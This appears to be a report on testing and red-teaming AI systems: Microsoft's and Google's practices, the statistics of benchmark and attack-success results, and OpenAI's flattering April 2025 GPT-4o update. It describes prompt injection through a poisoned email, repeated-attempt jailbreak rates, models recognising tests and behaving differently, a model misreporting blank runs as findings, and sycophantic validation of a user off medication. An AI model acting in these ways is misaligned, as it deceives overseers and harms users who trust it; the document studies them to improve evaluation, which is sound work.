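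One was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage a user's calendar. The Sensitive Uses team and the red team identified prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy among its main risks. The product team then ran its own evaluations and added safeguards. Cowork must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. That exception matters because someone who asks it to answer all of today's email has approved the sending in advance. Microsoft offered Cowork to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

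Microsoft reports that the evaluations showed "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but gives neither a success rate nor a point of comparison. It also reports how many products went through review, but not how many the reviewers delayed, changed or stopped.

### From a finding to a repeatable test

A red team can't retest every product after every update. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, a tool that turns a red-team finding into a test that engineers can run whenever they change an AI agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, RAMPART came from the AI Red Team, and Microsoft had already used it internally.

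RAMPART uses PyRIT's attacks but is meant for different users. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes PyRIT as a tool for security researchers who search for flaws in a finished system, and RAMPART as a tool for engineers still building one. To preserve the email finding as a test, an engineer would write a short program that connects to the assistant, gives it a poisoned email and checks what it does. For an agent, the test can check which tools it used and what it changed, as well as what it wrote. If the test fails, the engineers can block the update and treat the failure like any other bug.

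RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe runs, which is 80% in Microsoft's example. That threshold would be far too low for the email assistant, because a scammer can send the same message to thousands of people. However, the meaning of an attack's success rate depends on how the testers measured it.

A saved test can catch a known fault if it returns, but it can't discover a new one. Its results are also only as reliable as its scoring, and Microsoft's own researchers have found serious problems with the validity of common red-teaming metrics and of LLM judges. A second tool, ASSERT, which Microsoft released in June 2026, generates test cases from a written policy instead of a past attack. An engineer could use it to test a rule such as "never send an email without approval" before anyone had found a way to break it.

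### Google's rules of engagement

Red-teamers imitate criminals, so they need firm limits. Fabian and Rosenblatt set out the rules for Google's AI red team. The team may attack only systems, services and devices that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and it must never touch real customer data, even if it finds a flaw that would give it access. To keep the exercises realistic, the team creates artificial accounts to attack, so in an exercise like the one on the email assistant, both the victim and the inbox would be invented.

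The team must also log everything it does in detail. The log lets others check that nobody damaged live systems or data, protects red-teamers from false accusations, and helps Google's defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two sides compare the log with what the defenders noticed, so an exercise tests how well Google detects an attack as well as how well the product resists one.

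Bullwinkel and colleagues don't publish comparable rules for Microsoft. Written rules also need a test environment that enforces them, which several cybersecurity tests in 2026 lacked.

Microsoft's team looks for both security flaws and harmful content, while Google splits this work between teams. Google's AI red team imitates attackers such as criminals, hostile states and malicious insiders, and a separate trust and safety team tests for abusive content. Google's AI specialists also work with its traditional red team, which may first break into an internal system to give them the access they need to attack. This makes the exercises more realistic, because a real intruder would use whichever route was easier.

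### What red-teamers look for

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty saw red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and valued a high rate of successful attacks, wide coverage and variety. The other two treated it as classification, which means defining harmful content in advance and then measuring how accurately a system detects it.

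The interviewers attribute these views to people's training. They link the search view to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and the classification view to language processing. The connection looks weaker than they suggest. Only four interviewees named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field. Fourteen named language models or language processing, and at least 12 of those must have taken the search view.

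The interviews give clearer evidence of what this group overlooked. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single prompts, although some harmful replies emerge only over a longer conversation. None reported working with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Those who reused an existing dataset usually adopted its definition of harm, and one noticed that many of the supposedly different attacks in the dataset were the same request reworded. A team can therefore record many successful attacks after testing only a narrow range of them.

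Personal judgement also affected what they tested. One interviewee prioritized illegal advice over false news about celebrities because it seemed more serious. Another struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research.

Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about teams like Microsoft's. Microsoft's red-teamers do test longer conversations and consult outside specialists, but a company that hires mainly computer scientists could easily develop the same blind spots.

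The work can also be distressing. Red-teamers may spend their days reading abusive or violent material and thinking of ways to produce more. Majumdar and colleagues, citing research from OpenAI, warn that this can cause psychological harm and reduce productivity. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that teams need mental health resources and procedures that let people step away. Neither paper estimates how many red-teamers suffer harm. Automation could spare people some of the reading, but someone still has to judge the difficult cases, which may be the most disturbing.

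### Is red-teaming too vague, too narrow or just for show?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat. The exercises had little in common. In some, members of the public were paid to attack a model for 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two companies described work that lasted six or seven months. People with little time tended to repeat whichever attack was easiest. Any of these exercises could satisfy a law that simply required "red-teaming", and even companies with red-teaming experience asked NIST for clearer guidance.

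A looser search can still be useful. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and detailed instructions might have steered the testers away from it. The paper's question bank is a reasonable compromise, because teams answer questions about their purpose, resources and measure of success but remain free to choose their attacks. Microsoft's five-part scheme makes individual findings easier to compare, but it doesn't specify how much searching is enough. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem for regulators than for a team that knows its own product.

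Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams concentrate on models and neglect the people, organisations and other software around them. They cite a similar criticism in Microsoft's paper as evidence. Microsoft and Google both test whole products, so the criticism applies more to much academic work than to these two teams. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start early and stay involved until the product is retired. They concede that this would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI.

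Microsoft accepts part of this argument. It says that its most expensive safety failures almost always began with a design mistake that nobody questioned early enough, and that a red team often finds the problem when the product is largely built. In response, it released Clarity alongside RAMPART. Clarity asks developers about their goals and uses several AI reviewers to suggest how a design might fail. It could expose the email assistant's risks before anyone connected the assistant to an inbox, but it is less likely to persuade a company to abandon a product it wants to sell.

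The most serious charge is that companies use red-teaming to reassure the public. None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Only three produced public examples of the failures, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests that conflicting interests may keep employees from ever recommending that a release be blocked, and that outsiders who would recommend it often lack the power to enforce it.

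Releasing a product after fixing it can be the right decision, so the absence of cancelled launches proves little. The paper also covers only six cases, all from early 2024 or before, and acknowledges that companies may do more in private. Microsoft's repair of the video application shows that a finding can change a product, but the company chose that example itself. Microsoft could provide much better evidence by publishing how many serious findings its teams fixed, how many they accepted as residual risk and how many delayed a launch. It could do this without revealing how any attack worked.

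## How much a test result proves

A test result records what one version of a system did with particular inputs, scored in a particular way. The people who use the result want to know more, such as how often the system will fail next month or whether it is safe to launch. They have to infer from a sample to a rate, from a red-team exercise to a rate, from a score to the quality it is meant to measure, from a judge's verdicts to the correct ones, and from the test to later use. Each inference holds only under its own conditions, and simple arithmetic often shows how much a result can support.

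### From a sample to a rate

Suppose the handbook chatbot answers 450 of 500 questions correctly, or 90%. A different 500 questions would probably give a slightly different score. If the questions are a random sample of what employees ask, and getting one right or wrong doesn't affect the others, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here the margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the chatbot's long-run accuracy is probably between 87.4% and 92.6%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

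The handbook team's real test has only 200 questions, and a chatbot needs 180 correct answers to pass. At that size the margin of error is 4.2 points. A chatbot with a long-run accuracy of 87% would still pass about one time in eight, and one with an accuracy of exactly 90% would fail more than four times in ten. To give a 90% chatbot less than a 5% chance of passing by luck, the team would have to require 188 correct answers.

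The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. If the 500 questions consist of ten about each of 50 handbook pages, one outdated page can cause ten wrong answers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of questions per page and r is the correlation between answers about the same page. With a correlation of 0.3, the 500 questions provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 5 points.

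Few published tests meet these conditions or report a margin. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

#### More runs or more questions

A language model generates text by sampling from a range of likely continuations, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) notes that such systems come with no guarantee of correctness by default. A team can ask each question several times to average out this variation, but 5,000 answers to 500 questions are less informative than one answer each to 5,000 questions.

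NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that can be hard to tell apart from a single score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

Suppose the chatbot always answers 400 of the 500 questions correctly and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. Its average is still 90%, but the margin of error depends on which quantity the team wants to estimate.

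| Runs per question | Margin for these 500 questions | Margin for all similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 points |

Extra runs soon stop narrowing the margin of error for generalized accuracy, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. In its analysis of 22 models on three public benchmarks, NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A team choosing a model for its employees needs the wider margin for generalized accuracy, while the narrower margin for benchmark accuracy is enough for an engineer checking only whether yesterday's change affected the saved test set.

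NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each AI model. This method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. It can also show where errors come from. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but did much better on some questions than on others. A team that sees this pattern should look for what makes certain questions hard, while a team whose results vary more between attempts at the same question should look for what makes the answers unstable.

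An average can also mislead someone who depends on the system repeatedly. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time, with independent errors, will complete it five times in a row only 59% of the time. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University told NIST that their work on agent reliability bears directly on its benchmark guidance.

#### When testers see no failures

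A perfect score makes the margin formula useless, since it gives a margin of zero however few trials there were. It is better to ask how high the failure rate could be without making a perfect score surprising. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n.

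If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The system may never fail, but the result is also compatible with a rate that high. A single failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 4,700 in a million. A team would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence.

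Few teams can run that many trials, and even fewer can have people check the answers. For rare but serious failures, a safeguard outside the model often gives more protection than another round of tests. Ryt Bank's customers must approve each transfer, so the bank doesn't need to prove that its model misreads fewer than one amount in a million.

### From a red-team exercise to a rate

Red-teamers choose the inputs that seem most likely to cause trouble, so their results are not a sample of ordinary use. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". If one email makes Microsoft's assistant pass on a scammer's link, the weakness exists, no matter how many other emails the assistant handled properly.

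A failure to find anything is much harder to interpret. Even if a red-teamer makes 1,000 unsuccessful attempts, the 3 ÷ n bound doesn't apply, because a real attacker may try something the red-teamer didn't. Six weeks of work by specialists with full access to the system is still better evidence than an afternoon's work by a new employee, but no formula converts either into a failure rate.

Teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged to have succeeded. Attacks on the email assistant succeeded in 120 of 1,000 trials, a rate of 12%, but that rate applies only to the wordings and languages the team tried. Scammers may use others that work better or worse.

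#### One try or a hundred

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker whose attempts each succeed 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The risk is higher with the 80% share of safe runs in Microsoft's RAMPART example. If one message in five gets through, an attacker who sends ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

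The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of working. If each of 100 attacks works 1% of the time and the attacker tries each one 100 times, about 63 of them will work at least once. If instead one attack always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is still 1%, but only one attack will work no matter how often the attacker repeats them. A team therefore needs the success rate of each attack as well as the average.

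Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in an older open model, Llama 2. When they changed its settings to make its replies vary more, the average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% over most of the range of settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose sharply, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

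#### When two rates can be compared

Researchers have sometimes compared rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method got credit for a request if the best of 392 replies succeeded, while the old method had one reply per request. A method that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in another.

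They also sent the model each request from another study 50 times without any disguise, and it complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods in that study had reached 88% on the same model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they cast doubt on whether all the sophisticated methods worked better than repeating the request.

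Some of the requests in that study weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100%, even though only one request clearly broke the rules.

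They consider a comparison fair if it meets two conditions, that the rates estimate comparable quantities and that each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A bank choosing between two chatbots would therefore test both with the same harmful goals, allow the attacker the same access and number of tries, and define success the same way. The testers should also keep the result of every attempt, because an unfair comparison may be impossible to repair later without those records.

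Such a test can give a meaningful ranking for the attacks it covers. It can't estimate real attacks unless the bank knows what attackers will try and how often, which it usually doesn't.

### From a score to a construct

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about the quality being tested, such as reasoning or safety. Adding more questions can't provide it on its own. If all 500 questions for the handbook chatbot are about parental leave, the team may measure its accuracy on that topic very precisely but learn little about whether it can explain the pension scheme.

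In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the benchmark papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The definition of "harmlessness", for example, is contested because people disagree about what counts as harm. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

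The required format can also distort a score. About a fifth of the benchmarks asked for structured output, which some models have trouble producing, so a model might give the right answer but lose the point for a misplaced bracket. A model that does well on an exam that bans calculators may still make mistakes with larger numbers, because such exams use numbers that are easy to work with.

The review covers papers published up to 2024, most of them by researchers, so companies' private tests may be better or worse. Two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52, corrected for chance), so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the shortage of realistic tasks and error margins is too large to be explained by how the reviewers coded the papers.

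Reviewers at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, have also found problems in more recent tests. Of eight benchmarks they reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four didn't come with enough information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

#### High scores and real work

Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them led the index.

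*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the items on a checklist for human employees, but Epoch would have rejected every task or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. It could still earn checklist credit for the code, the analysis and the write-up, although the conclusion was wrong.

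The October round used only 11 tasks, so failing one completely instead of fully succeeding would lower a model's average by nine points. Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the averages leave out some work that AI already does well. The finding that none of the models could replace an employee on these tasks is therefore more reliable than any model's exact average.

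A combined index can hide differences among benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. On this evidence, a company that wanted help with its code would have chosen the wrong model if it had looked only at the overall ranking.

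#### Checking what a score measures

Psychologists have long faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They check for convergent validity, which means that a score rises and falls with other measures of the same construct, and for discriminant validity, which means that it doesn't track measures of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

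NatWest could check whether a helpfulness score is valid by comparing it with the outcomes of past conversations. If the score is valid, customers in high-scoring conversations should more often have their problem solved and less often call back about it. If the score follows the length of the reply more closely than either of these outcomes, it is probably measuring wordiness. The bank could run this check on a few hundred conversations, which is much cheaper than launching a chatbot that has learned to give needlessly long replies.

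### From a judge's verdicts to the true rate

Suppose the bank uses an LLM judge to look for replies that break its rules, and the judge flags 5% of 10,000 conversations. The bank has already compared the judge with human labels, as the handbook team did, and found a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The judge therefore wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies.

The flagged rate mixes true and false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues write the relationship as

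flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, the true rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87, or about 2.3%, which is less than half the flagged rate of 5%.

| | Breaks the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
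| Flagged | 207 | 293 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 9,477 | 9,500 |
| Total | 230 | 9,770 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms, for the same reason that most of the sepsis alerts at Michigan were. Scoring a million conversations instead of 10,000 would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's errors. If the true specificity were 96%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, and at 98% it would be 3.4%. Suppose the bank estimated specificity from 200 acceptable replies, and the judge wrongly flagged six of them. The true false-alarm rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, and the true violation rate anywhere from zero to more than 4%. When violations are rare, the bank should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on acceptable replies. It could also have people read a random sample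 of the unflagged conversations and all 500 flagged ones, which would settle how many of the flagged ones were real violations.

#### A judge can favour one system

A judge that made the same mistakes on every system could still rank them correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a judge whose mistakes differ between systems. Two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet it reports harm rates of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches 76% of the second system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones.

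In practice, a judge can make more errors on one system than on another. Earlier researchers noticed that two kinds of judge often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Measured attack success rates have also fallen as replies got longer, perhaps because length affects the judge's accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

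The same applies to two versions of one product. If the handbook chatbot's new model writes longer answers, an unchanged LLM judge may become stricter or more lenient. Before concluding that the product improved or got worse, the team should compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample from each version. Human labels contain mistakes too, so for contested qualities such as offensiveness, the "true rate" means the rate at which careful people using the bank's written definition would object.

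### From the test to later use

Even a valid and precise result describes how the system performed when it was tested. The model, the documents, the users and the attackers can all change afterward, and each change weakens the result in a different way.

The vendor may replace the model, and the team may rewrite its instructions. Small changes elsewhere also add up. If the human resources staff revise a random 5% of the handbook's pages each month, about 26% of the pages will have changed after six months. The test questions about those pages may now have different correct answers, so a team that reuses the old test could find a fault where there is none, or miss a real one. Users change as well, and a model can do badly on people unlike those in the vendor's data, as happened with Michigan's patients.

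Testers sometimes run a different version of a model from the one the public gets. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers disabled the safeguards against misuse to measure what the models could do. They state that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards active, as they are in public use. Treating the results as a measure of the public product's risk would therefore overstate that risk, but they are useful for judging how much depends on the safeguards.

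#### Attackers who adapt

Attackers, unlike ordinary users, look for attacks that still work. Suppose an email assistant resists 495 of 500 known attacks, so 1% succeed. Once scammers discover the five that work, they will stop sending the other 495. The share of attacks that succeed could then rise from 1% to nearly 100% without any change in the assistant.

A fixed set of attacks is a poor way to forecast future losses. It is more useful to know how much time and skill a new attacker needs to find a way in. A red team can estimate this by attacking the repaired system afresh, with knowledge of the new defences. If a break took two days before the repair and three weeks after it, the repair has made the system harder to break, even though the team succeeded both times.

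#### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company with an implausible name or a file containing only bait. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) notes that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which makes pre-release testing less reliable.

A model that recognises tests can make its measured failure rate too low. Suppose that it recognises 80% of the test cases and behaves perfectly in all of them, but fails at a steady rate in the other cases and in real use. Testers would measure only a fifth of that rate, so a measured failure rate of 1% would mean 5% in practice. Recognition also weakens the bound drawn from trials without failures. If the model recognised 900 of 1,000 such trials, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper bound on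 its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%.

A model that recognises a test may still act exactly as it otherwise would, so evidence of recognition is not evidence of deception. It might also behave worse in a test, if it concludes that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. To check whether recognition changes behaviour, testers can write two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one as close as possible to real work, and compare the failure rates. A large difference means that the artificial version shouldn't be trusted, but a small one is less conclusive because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

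Real use provides the best check on all these problems, but it comes after the release decision. NIST has tried to bring evaluation closer to real use in its ARIA programme by combining three kinds of evidence. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains that model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming looks for misuse, and field testing has people use the system in realistic scenarios. In a March 2026 report on monitoring, NIST accepts the value of tests before release but sees a growing need to monitor systems in real settings too.

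### What official guidance covers

NIST's draft AI 800-2, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, offers teams some help with these inferences. It is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently test AI. It covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, but considers them particularly useful where time, expertise or money is short.

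AI 800-3 followed in February and covers the statistics. It mainly advises evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions. Following this advice, the handbook team might report that version 14 of its chatbot answered 180 of 200 randomly sampled questions correctly, using one run per question and two human graders, and that its estimated accuracy on similar questions is 90%, give or take 4.2 points. A manager who reads only "90% accurate" would not know that the next test could easily give 87%.

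Other guidance leaves more of the interpretation to the tester. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations but excludes red-teaming and the interpretation of results. In its report on the ARIA pilot, NIST says it is still developing ways to capture measurement uncertainty. In November 2026 it opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's current name for AI, and uplift is the extra ability people gain from using AI.

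NIST has also begun to run tests itself. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme uses test data that models can't have seen, and starts with models that handle both images and text. Using unseen data prevents leaked questions from raising a model's score without any improvement in its ability. A bank still needs to test its own chatbot, because unseen questions about photographs may not resemble what its customers ask.

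### What a test can establish

A single failure proves that a system can fail. If an assistant has sent one user's private messages to a stranger, its developers know that their safeguards against this don't always work. Proving this requires no random sample or margin of error, only a record good enough for someone else to confirm the failure. A red-team finding can therefore justify delaying a launch even when nobody knows how often the failure would occur.

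Tests can also establish a regression, most easily when the old and new versions answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. The evidence comes from the questions whose results changed. Suppose the handbook chatbot's score falls from 180 to 170 out of 200 after an update. The update might have broken 20 answers and repaired 10, or broken 12 and repaired 2. If breaking and repairing were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about 10% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1% of the time. The second result is therefore much stronger evidence that the update did harm, although the score fell by ten answers in both cases.

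A ranking of two systems is sound if the difference between their scores is larger than chance would explain and both were tested under the same conditions, including the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, when the benchmark's organisers connected the model through their standard software, and 99.9% when they used a different connection called a Provider Adapter, EconoTimes reported in October 2026. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score. Both results are genuine, but a rival that scored 80% would be ahead of Astra on the first result and far behind it on the second. A buyer should compare models in the set-up that its own product will use.

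## OpenAI's decision to release the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence it had before the launch and why it went ahead.

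### What changed in training

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

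The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, if a user asked about a poor business plan, the model could give a frank reply or a flattering one.

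| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 20% | Total if feedback counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once feedback counts for more than about 29% of the total. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of feedback would be harmless separately, but together they would push it past 29%. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so a fault of this kind may appear only in the combined model.

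Training on user ratings is also risky. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. ChatGPT users do both when they write a prompt and click thumbs-up on the reply.

### Which checks could stop a launch

OpenAI described several kinds of check before release.

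| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Estimate of how useful the model would be |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers using the model and judging its behaviour | Advice based on judgement |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Blocking |
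| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming | Severe risks such as cyberattacks, and known or new harms | Part of the safety checks for the most advanced models, with red-teaming also for risky new kinds of product |
| Small A/B tests | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence of what users liked |

OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as "blocking". It also had tests for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. A bad result on a non-blocking test has an effect only if someone decides to act on it.

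The tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse, so a sycophantic model could pass most of them and still harm someone asking for advice in good faith.

### The evidence before the launch

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

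Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

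The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal testing. But if the channel predated the launch, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than "slightly off".

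OpenAI saw its decision as whether to withhold an update with good test results because experts had subjective objections. It released the update because users in the test had responded positively, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Why the A/B test favoured the fault

An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so a difference in ratings between two large groups probably comes from the model. A/B tests are therefore strong evidence, but only about what they measure.

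OpenAI's test measured user approval, but the fault was that the model's replies were too geared toward winning approval. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old version's rated replies and 64% of the new version's. With 5,000 independent ratings for each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points. With 50,000, it is about 0.6. The larger test makes the company more certain that users like the new version, but it doesn't show whether flattery is the reason.

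Users' approval also influenced the update at three stages. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' ratings, picked HH from several candidates partly because users preferred it, and then treated users' liking for HH as a reason to launch. The three signals were not independent evidence. Picking the most popular of several versions tends to favour the most flattering one, even if nobody intends it.

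Relying on short-term feedback and average ratings also made the problem harder to detect. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy praise at first and be worse off for it months later. Serious harm may also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. If a model endangers one user in 1,000, a test on 10,000 people will include about ten such users, and their ratings will barely change the average and may even be among the highest.

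After the launch, people began asking ChatGPT deliberately bad questions and comparing the answers. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Someone praised for a sincere idea may think the praise is deserved, but thousands of people comparing replies can see that the model praises everyone. This probably explains much of why the public reaction was so loud after a quiet test.

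Testers could have measured sycophancy directly by asking a factual question neutrally, asking it again with a mistaken opinion attached, and counting how often the model changed its answer to agree. They could also have submitted bad plans and counted how many the model praised. Such tests already existed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links to two public sets of sycophancy tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

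### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Complaints started immediately. Georgetown Law cites one case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

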